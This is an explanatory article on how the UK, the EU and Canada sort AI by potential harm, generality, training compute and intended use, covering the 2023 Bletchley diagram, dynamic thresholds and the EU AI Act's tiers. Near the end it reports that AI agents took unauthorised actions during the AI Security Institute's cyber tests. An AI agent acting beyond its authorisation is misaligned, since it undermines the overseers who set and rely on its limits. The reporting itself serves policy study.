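# How Governments Classify AI Models by Potential Harm and Generality

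## Models, uses and the two scales on which governments sort them

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sort it into classes that determine the legal duties of companies and public bodies. Depending on the class, a company may have no duties, or it may have to test its product for dangerous abilities, report serious accidents, guard the software against theft, or keep it off the market. Officials have mainly sorted AI either by its abilities and the range of work it can do, or by what it is used for. The United Kingdom took the first approach in its diagram of harm against generality for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both.

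### Model, system and use

An AI model is a trained program, before anyone builds it into a product. A language model, for example, produces text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts those numbers using a large amount of text until the model predicts text well.

Suppose a software firm buys access to the model and builds a recruitment tool on it. The firm adds a page where employers upload applications, written instructions for scoring each application against the job description, and a database of earlier vacancies for the tool to consult. The tool is an AI system, meaning a product or service built on one or more models. If an employer runs four hundred applications through it and an applicant with a two-year gap in her career receives a rejection, that is a use of the system.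 Nobody trained the model to reject job applicants, and someone else may be using it to translate recipes at the same time.

The boundary between model and system is less settled than the example suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Many of them are ambiguous about where the model ends and the system begins. Their paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and the structure that holds them, and that everything else belongs to the system. Under this definition, the recruitment firm's scoring instructions and its database of vacancies are part of the system but not the model.

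Where the line falls can decide who is to blame. If the tool marks people down for career gaps because the firm's instructions tell it to, the firm is the obvious party to pursue. If the model acquired the tendency in training, the firm may not know about it and may be unable to remove it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court found that the parts they had added around the model had drawn out the material, and it did not fault the model. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. It let the service return once OpenAI, the developer, had added disclosures to the product, although the data may well have stayed in the model.

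Where a system ends is also debatable. Many later laws borrow their wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which in 2019 described a system as having some means of acting on the world. On a strict reading, credit-scoring software is not a system unless one counts the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan as part of it. The same problem arises with a recruitment tool that only ranks applicants and leaves a manager to reject them.

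### Generality and potential harm

Generality is the range of distinct tasks a model can do competently. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products, while a narrow model does one task or a few related ones. Generality has no standard measure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do is not feasible. Models at either end of the scale are fairly easy to classify, but those in the middle, such as image generators, are harder. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, gave DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from written descriptions, as an example of a narrow system. The European Commission, however, accepts that such models may count as general-purpose, because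 they can make a wide range of pictures for many uses.

Potential harm is how much damage a model could do, or help somebody do, taking into account how likely the damage is. When planning its summit, the UK government focused on two kinds of harm. One was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help prepare a biological attack or a cyber-attack. The other was loss of control over an advanced system that does not behave as people intend.

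A model can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The most advanced language models rank high on both generality and potential harm, since a model that can write a bank's software can also help a thief look for security flaws in it. A small language model, with perhaps a billion parameters where the largest have hundreds of billions, is still fairly general because it can summarise, translate and chat, but it does these things too weakly to help an attacker much. A model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses would be narrow but very dangerous if it could suggest changes that make a virus spread more easily. A chess program is narrow and practically harmless.

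In practice, more general models tend to have more potential for harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two reasons: abilities that are useful in general are often useful to wrongdoers, and people rely more heavily on more capable models, so a failure can do more harm. The UK government expected a small set of potential harms to come mostly from "frontier" models, its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, but also from a few very specific narrow systems. Governments still need both scales, because one that measured only generality would burden the small language model unnecessarily and overlook the potential harm from the virus model.

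Neither scale measures the harm to the job applicant, which came from the purpose the employer used the tool for. A simple program that counted keywords could have harmed her in the same way, though it could not attack a bank. A government that wants to prevent this kind of harm therefore has to classify purposes, either alongside the two scales or instead of them.

### Why classes, and what they attach to

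Sorting AI lets a government avoid putting the same duties on every system, which would be expensive. Testing for dangerous abilities, writing risk assessments and paying auditors take money and skilled staff, and most AI, such as junk-mail filters, chess programs and photo-sharpening software, doesn't warrant that spending. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls duties on models that pose no catastrophic risk a "compliance tax". In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI supports defined limits because they help keep rules proportionate and narrow.

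The limits also have to be clear. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, a company that cannot tell whether a rule covers it may spend too much out of caution, or spend too little and be penalized. Some of the harm then falls on the public, through lawsuits over the rule's scope and weaker protection from the risk.

Governments can classify the model, its use or its developer. In the recruitment example, a rule about models would bind the company that trained the language model, because of what the model can do in any setting. A rule about uses would cover every tool for screening job applicants, including keyword counters, and would bind the software firm and the employer. A rule about developers depends on facts about the company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI, and can exempt a start-up even if its model is no different from a large company's. Legislators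 can also combine these approaches, for instance by regulating powerful models only when a large company makes them.

The choice depends partly on who has the relevant knowledge. EU law distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems, and deployers, which are the organisations that put a system to use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting in which the system runs. For example, when an employer uses a language model to help fill a vacancy, the company that trained the model can examine its parameters, which the employer has probably never seen, but doesn't know about the vacancy.

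### Training compute

When governments classify models rather than uses, they usually measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train the model. This total is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and does not depend on how fast the chips run. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

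For many language models a rule of thumb, which the European Commission also offers to developers, gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error and which way to adjust it, and that takes about four more.

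Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. One has 70 billion parameters:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result agrees with the total Meta published. About 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed would need a week to do that much arithmetic. Several laws and government orders set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as the EU does, or at 10^26, as a US federal order did in 2023. The smaller Llama model used less compute than either threshold, while the larger used nearly four times the lower threshold but well under the higher one.

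A mixture-of-experts model, a common design, uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and only those belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give about 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

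Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 estimates of each kind and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, unless a model is close to one.

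Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions or reasons better. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding this later training, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that it took about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said they would probably not have foreseen the shift.

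### Proxies, thresholds and their errors

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an easily measured proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. More compute generally yields a more capable model, and a more capable model can generally do more harm. Both relationships are loose, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Much of compute's appeal is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a test of capability generally needs a finished model.

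A threshold is the value of a measure above which a model enters a class. Wherever officials set it, some models will probably land on the wrong side. A class is over-inclusive when it includes harmless models, and under-inclusive when it leaves out dangerous ones. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech but took 10^24 FLOP to train. A rule based only on compute, with a threshold below that figure, would be over-inclusive because it would treat this model like a chatbot.

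The Llama family shows how under-inclusion can arise. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training, so the 70-billion-parameter model benefits from a great deal of computation not counted in its own 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model had been dangerous, a model below the threshold might have inherited some of what made it dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation raises a similar objection, that models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

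Lowering the threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more dangerous ones. Adding a second test can help, but which error it reduces depends on whether a model must meet either test or both. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts two drafts of a California bill. The earlier draft covered models that passed a compute threshold *or* had equivalent performance, which widened the class and guarded against missing dangerous models. The later draft covered only models that passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which narrowed the class and guarded against covering harmless ones.

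A threshold may soon become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Commercial machines soon became fast enough to make the figure obsolete, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little. AI thresholds can also come to cover too few models, because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still considers training compute a workable proxy for the frontier, provided that definitions keep changing and take capability into account. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) proposes using the threshold only as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny.

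## The United Kingdom's 2023 diagram of harm and generality

The UK government drew its diagram to decide what the first AI Safety Summit would discuss. The summit ran for two days in November 2023 at Bletchley Park and had room for about 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They could not cover all of AI in that time, so officials sorted it by potential harm and generality and left half of the resulting categories off the agenda.

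### The four boxes

The diagram has two boxes for narrow AI and two for general-purpose models:

| | Narrow | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Frontier AI, such as the most advanced large language models |
| **Out of scope** | Low-risk narrow systems | Foundation models below the frontier |

The UK government borrowed Stanford University's definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data at large scale so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government's discussion paper gave as examples the language models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude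 and Google's Bard.

Officials also limited the agenda to two types of harm, misuse and loss of control. Within misuse, they focused on non-state actors and left out what governments might do with the same models.

The test for being in scope differs by column. Narrow AI is in scope if it is dangerous, while a general-purpose model is in scope if it is among the most advanced, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The government evidently expected the most advanced general-purpose models to be the dangerous ones, since it thought the harms it had chosen were most likely to arise at the frontier.

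Neither axis has numbers, and the government did not name a measure for either. This hardly mattered for an agenda, since no company took on a legal duty because of the box its model fell in, and the discussion paper carried a notice that it was not government policy. Difficulties arise when one tries to use the boxes as legal classes.

### A moving frontier

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was frontier AI at the time of the summit. OpenAI and its rivals have since released much stronger models, so GPT-4 now belongs with the foundation models below the frontier, in a box the summit excluded. But if GPT-4 could help somebody write malicious software in 2023, the same parameters could still do so today.

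OpenAI can withdraw an old model from its service, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies are in circulation.

An old model can even become more dangerous after it leaves the class. The UK government's discussion paper lists several ways to improve a finished model: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, further training on specialised data, and "scaffolds", which are programs that let a model plan a task and carry it out step by step. These cost little compared with the original training, so many people could apply them. A criminal group might use them to make an old model twice as useful to it, even though the model remained well below the frontier.

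The relative definition still has advantages. It never needs amending, and it directs attention to the models that people understand least. The discussion paper reported that users frequently discover abilities that testing before release had missed, which is a good reason to concentrate on the newest models. Defenders may also have had time to adapt to an older model, for instance by repairing the security flaws it can find. The definition is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing what to discuss or test first. It works less well for a continuing duty, because if the law required developers of frontier AI to protect their models' parameters from theft, a company could stop protecting its model as soon as a competitor released a better one.

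The word "match" is also ambiguous, because the definition does not specify how close a model has to come, or at which tasks. A model might lead the field in programming but trail it in biology. The UK government acknowledged that it was still working out where the frontier lay.

The class could also include harmless models. According to the 2023 discussion paper, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal, struggled with most tasks, and the abilities a model would need to escape human control were not yet advanced enough to pose a significant risk. The summit covered the models available at the time largely because of what later models might do.

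### Powerful narrow systems

The box for dangerous narrow AI received less attention. The discussion paper left out three "powerful narrow" systems by name: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the image generator DALL·E 3. The stated reason was that they cannot do as wide a variety of tasks as frontier AI, even though the diagram had included narrow AI because it could be dangerous.

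Omitting AlphaGo matters little, because it belongs among the low-risk narrow systems. AlphaFold is harder to place. Its predictions are useful in medicine, but the box for dangerous narrow AI seems designed for questions such as whether tools of this general kind could also help somebody make a pathogen. Officials were aware of the subject, since the discussion paper's glossary defines "biological design tools" as systems that can help design new proteins or other biological agents. But the diagram does not identify which powerful narrow systems the government regarded as dangerous, and offers only the example of bioengineering.

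The UK government acknowledged that it could not know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. It also said that general models might use narrow ones as tools. Suppose a language model plans laboratory experiments and uses a protein-design model whenever it needs a new molecule. The danger might come from the combination of the two, which a diagram that places each model separately does not show.

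### The dispute over present harms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, and AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation based in Berlin, were among those who criticised the summit's scope for leaving out harms that AI was already causing. The agenda excluded harm to a rejected job applicant, or to a person whom a biased system wrongly flagged for fraud, unless it could be described as misuse or loss of control.

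The government's documents give the critics some support. In the introduction to the summit, officials described AI safety as preventing many types of harm, including psychological and economic harm, to individuals as well as nations. By that description, the job applicant's case is a safety matter. The discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The summit still made loss of control one of its two focuses, though some experts doubted it would ever occur, and left out discrimination, even though nobody doubted that it occurs.

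The UK government answered that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that other bodies were better placed to deal with them. It pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, as well as its own March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It wanted the summit to complement this work rather than repeat it. It also arranged four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, partly so that people could raise other issues.

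How good this answer is depends on whether the other bodies could act. It seems a fair way to divide up international meetings, because the risks from frontier models were newer and had less of a forum of their own. It is weaker domestically, because the white paper gave existing regulators principles to apply but no new legal powers, and within months the government itself was describing a case of discrimination that existing law could not properly address.

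### Three types of AI in 2024

That case appears in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the public consultation on the white paper. By then officials were thinking about regulation, and they replaced the four boxes with three types of AI:

- **Highly capable general-purpose AI** is frontier AI under another name. The government expected such models to range from novice to expert ability, with superhuman performance in places.
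- **Highly capable narrow AI** means foundation models that do a narrow set of tasks, normally within one field such as biology, at or above the level of today's most advanced models. These would generally be superhuman within their field.
- **Agentic AI** means systems that competently complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, programming environments and narrow AI models.

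Here a narrow system qualifies because it is very good at something, whereas in the diagram it came into scope because it was dangerous. A superhuman weather-forecasting model would therefore seem to fit as well as a model that designs viruses. The wording is also awkward because the same document's glossary defines foundation models by their adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

Neither of the diagram's scales measures whether an AI is agentic. An agent is a system, typically a general-purpose model with a scaffold and some tools, so one product can be both agentic and built on a highly capable general-purpose model. Unlike the diagram, the agentic category has a place for a language model that uses a protein-design tool.

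*UK Government develops its AI regulation framework*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, contrasted this approach with the EU's sorting by risk. It described the British scheme as classifying AI systems by capability and, separately, risks by outcome. The government grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and autonomy, so one document again covered both the harms that the summit had referred elsewhere and the others.

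### Regulation by use, with an exception

For most AI, however, the government wanted to regulate by use rather than by type, arguing that the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. For example, the data protection authority would oversee personal data, and the medicines regulator would oversee medical devices. The government set aside £10 million to improve the regulators' skills and chose, for the time being, not to legally require them to follow the principles.

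The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises the UK's approach as adaptable but argues that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to carry it out.

The government made an exception for highly capable general-purpose systems and used a fictional case to explain why. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates and that it runs on a foundation model that a foreign company trained on biased employment records.

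Ms Smith would normally bring her claim against the accountancy firm, though in limited circumstances she might be able to bring it against Quantum Talent Technologies. The UK government observed that it is difficult to hold anyone other than the organisation that deploys the tool liable under equality law, although the company that trained the model may be the only one able to correct the fault.

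General-purpose models make this worse because so many products share them. If a hospital's software and a recruitment tool both depend on the same biased model, one fault causes harm in two sectors, and neither sector's regulator has the whole model within its remit. A narrow system is more likely to have a regulator already, so the government left highly capable narrow AI for later, while allowing that it might need different measures if it had dangerous capabilities. That is reasonable for a model that reads X-rays, but it is less obvious which existing regulator would oversee a model that designs viruses.

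The summit had left bias to other forums, but the government came to use it as one of its main examples of why it might need to regulate the most capable models. The critics of 2023 could fairly have cited this change in support of their argument.

### Dynamic thresholds

The government still had to decide which general-purpose models would count as highly capable. It proposed "dynamic thresholds" that officials could change quickly as the technology advanced. The first thresholds would use two proxies to forecast a model's capabilities. One was training compute, and the other was capability benchmarking, which means testing a model in particular areas of risk to find where high capability brings high risk. The government thought the two together could predict capability reasonably well for the time being, though it might need a range of thresholds.

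It gave no numbers and did not settle whether a model would have to cross both thresholds or only one. Its open questions included what form a "compound threshold" should take and whether compute was a useful proxy at all.

Relying on forecasts is also a problem because general performance is easier to predict than a specific ability, such as helping with a biological attack. According to the UK government's discussion paper, average performance across many tasks improves fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, but nobody could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a model would gain.

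"Dynamic" also leaves open which way the threshold should move. Suppose officials had set one at 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The discussion paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that rate held for three years, a developer in 2026 could match the weakest model originally covered with an eighth of the compute:

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP

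To go on covering models of the same ability, officials would have to lower the threshold to about that level. But the government also wanted to burden only the small number of developers building the most powerful systems, and those developers keep using more compute. The discussion paper put the growth in training compute over the previous decade at a factor of 55 million, or nearly sixfold a year. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by about 210:

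10^25 × 210 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

To cover only the leaders, as the moving frontier of 2023 did, officials would therefore have to raise the threshold to about 2 × 10^27. They would have to lower it instead if they wanted to keep a model in the class for as long as it was dangerous. By 2026 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than a thousand, though these are rough estimates and neither trend need continue at its old rate.

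Capability benchmarking could in principle resolve this, since a fixed score on a test, such as one of knowledge useful for biological weapons, does not change when competitors improve. But more developers would reach that score over time, and the class would no longer be small. The government did not say which aim it would give up.

The duties were also undecided. The UK government mentioned openness about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and measures against misuse and unfair bias. It would legislate only if existing measures had become inadequate, it doubted that all relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It also had to be confident that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly limiting innovation and competition. These conditions are demanding, and a government could cite any unmet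 one as a reason to wait. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the case for a law but feared that the government's caution would cause unnecessary delay.

### Policy since 2024

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and promised in that month's King's Speech to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. No government bill based on the dynamic thresholds appears to have followed. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The first of the ten gaps they listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, roughly the same position as after the 2024 response.

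Ministers have considered narrower powers. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By September ministers were looking at powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

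The government came closest to legislating on 19 October 2026, when it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The government said the amendment would help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile commentary, interprets it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse.

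If Smith's reading is right, the clause, unlike the diagram, sorts models by who relies on them. If an energy company or data centre relies on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier, bringing both developer and model within the bill. The bill might then cover a modest model running in a power station's control room but not a far more capable one with no such customer.

A backbench amendment to the same bill would instead classify AI systems by outcome. Computer Weekly reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down data centres when an AI system poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. This power would not require a list of covered models, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time.

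The UK examines frontier models through the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government says the Institute focuses on the most advanced current capabilities and any future developments, and considers both open models and those whose developers control access. The government named no compute figure or test score that would qualify a model for examination. The Institute has examined models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWEEK, agents powered by each model took unauthorised actions during the Institute's cyber tests in 2026.

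The choice also depends on the developers. Leading companies have pledged to give the Institute priority access, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release. The Institute can download an open-weight model without permission, but only after release, when no one can recall it. The Institute's tests also do not place a model in a legal class. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. If it finds a dangerous capability, its main recourse is to discuss safeguards with the developer.

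The committee wanted Parliament to grant the missing powers. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the leading models come from the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to them if it legislated alone. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for," he told the BBC, as quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026).

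The fear has some basis, but the available figures do not show how large the effect would be. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. The extra four points in the EU might reflect the AI Act or the EU's other rules on data and competition.

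## Tiers for uses in the European Union and Canada

The UK left most uses of AI to existing regulators, whereas the European Union wrote a list of uses into law and attached duties to them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and, in a separate set of tiers, general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act has four levels for systems. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires transparency about certain others, and leaves the rest almost unregulated. Canada's federal government scores each of its own decision-making systems with a questionnaire, rather than using a list, and derives an impact level from the total.

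### The provider's stated purpose

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use, but a company must first establish that its product is an AI system, which depends on the technology. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making program qualifies, because the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A program that counts keywords chosen by a recruiter probably falls outside the Act, even if it rejects the same applicants as a tool built on a language model.

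The tier then depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising. In the Commission's view, a product presented as useful for almost anything also counts as high-risk, unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. This could affect many general chatbots, because a chatbot that can summarise contracts can also perform high-risk tasks such as ranking CVs.

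Customers can also change a system's purpose. If an employer sets up a chatbot to score job applicants, even though its maker has clearly excluded recruitment, the employer takes on the provider's duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, normally obliges the chatbot's maker to give the new provider documentation and technical access. But if the maker has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, that obligation does not apply, and the employer would be responsible for a model it has no way to examine.

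### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists harmful manipulation, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, and indiscriminate collection of face images to build recognition databases. It also lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and police use of live remote identification in public places. These eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

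Many of the bans depend on context. Software that reads emotions from faces is illegal in an office unless it serves a medical or safety purpose, but in most other places it is high-risk. Police may not normally identify passers-by from live camera footage, but the Act allows them to search the recording afterwards under conditions, as a high-risk use.

The ninth ban, which covers "nudification" apps, depends partly on what a system can do and how well its provider has restrained it, while the rest of the tier depends mostly on purpose and setting. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for the purpose of making the prohibited images. A provider also breaks it by selling a system without reasonable safeguards if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. An image generator advertised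 for fashion design could therefore be illegal to sell if it readily undresses people in photographs, while a similar generator with effective filters stays lawful. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material.

### High risk through product law

An AI system that is not banned can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission gives the example of an AI component in robot-assisted surgery.

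The Digital Omnibus changed this route. Its recitals say that the Act's definition of a safety component did not give providers "the necessary clarity" and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not if it serves only convenience, efficiency or performance. For example, software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would be in the high-risk tier, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

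The narrowing is limited, because any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The waiting-time software would count if its failure could make the lift move with its doors open. The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

AI that serves as a safety component in a factory machine remains high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. More generally, the Commission may lift particular duties in the AI Act where another product law already gives equal protection.

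### High risk through the listed fields

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk by this route, however harmful it might be, but the Commission can add or remove uses under set conditions.

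These uses are defined narrowly. The list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores a company from its accounts. An accounting firm may run a system that detects money laundering without entering the law enforcement category, because the firm acts to meet its own legal obligations and not on behalf of the police. A gate that matches a traveller's face to her passport photograph is outside the biometric category unless it also compares her face with a criminal database.

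Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission reasons that having a person check the output does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, along with risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and accuracy, so it would be odd if promising oversight removed the other duties.

### The exemption and profiling

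Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the list in Annex III but has no material influence on decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a decision.
- It looks for patterns or departures in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
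- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants by suitability does this, so it cannot qualify for the exemption even if the ranking is only preparatory and a manager makes the final choice.

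The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the registration form. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. An error may still go unnoticed for a long time, since nobody has to approve the assessment in advance.

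### One recruitment tool in several versions

A recruitment tool that ranks applicants is a standard example of a high-risk system. Recruiters can override the ranking, but they start from it, and the tool might push down women or people with disabilities. Small changes to the product move it to another tier:

| Version of the tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants partly by the emotions on their faces in video interviews | Prohibited | Emotion recognition at work |
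| Ranks applicants by their CVs | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and flags, for example, unexplained career gaps | High-risk | Influences selection, and profiling rules out the exemption |
| Organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
| Confirms with the official register that an applicant is a qualified lawyer | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
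| Ranks vacancies for a job-seeker who uses it herself | Not a listed use | The employer has no part in it |

The first row relies on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which extend the workplace ban to applicants. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. A tool that inferred enthusiasm from the text of a cover letter would not be banned, but it would still be high-risk because it evaluates candidates. The other rows follow examples in *Employment*, a Commission guide to uses in that field.

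The provider of the CV database has to document and register its exemption, but the provider of the job-seeker's tool does not, because its product was never on the list. The job-seeker's tool may use the same model as the ranking tool and make the same comparison between a CV and a job description. If an employment agency runs the tool and its staff use the results to suggest vacancies, the tool becomes high-risk, because the agency now influences which jobs people hear about.

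Use-based classification is meant to work this way, since it follows the power that one party has over another. But it also means that a supplier can cross a legal boundary by adding a feature. The exempt database lets recruiters search CVs. The Commission lists as high-risk a tool that searches an agency's CV database by experience and skills and generates a shortlist. If the exempt database's supplier changed its search to show the best matches first, it would seem to have built the high-risk tool.

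### Transparency duties and minimal risk

Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rules have other exceptions, including some for police use.

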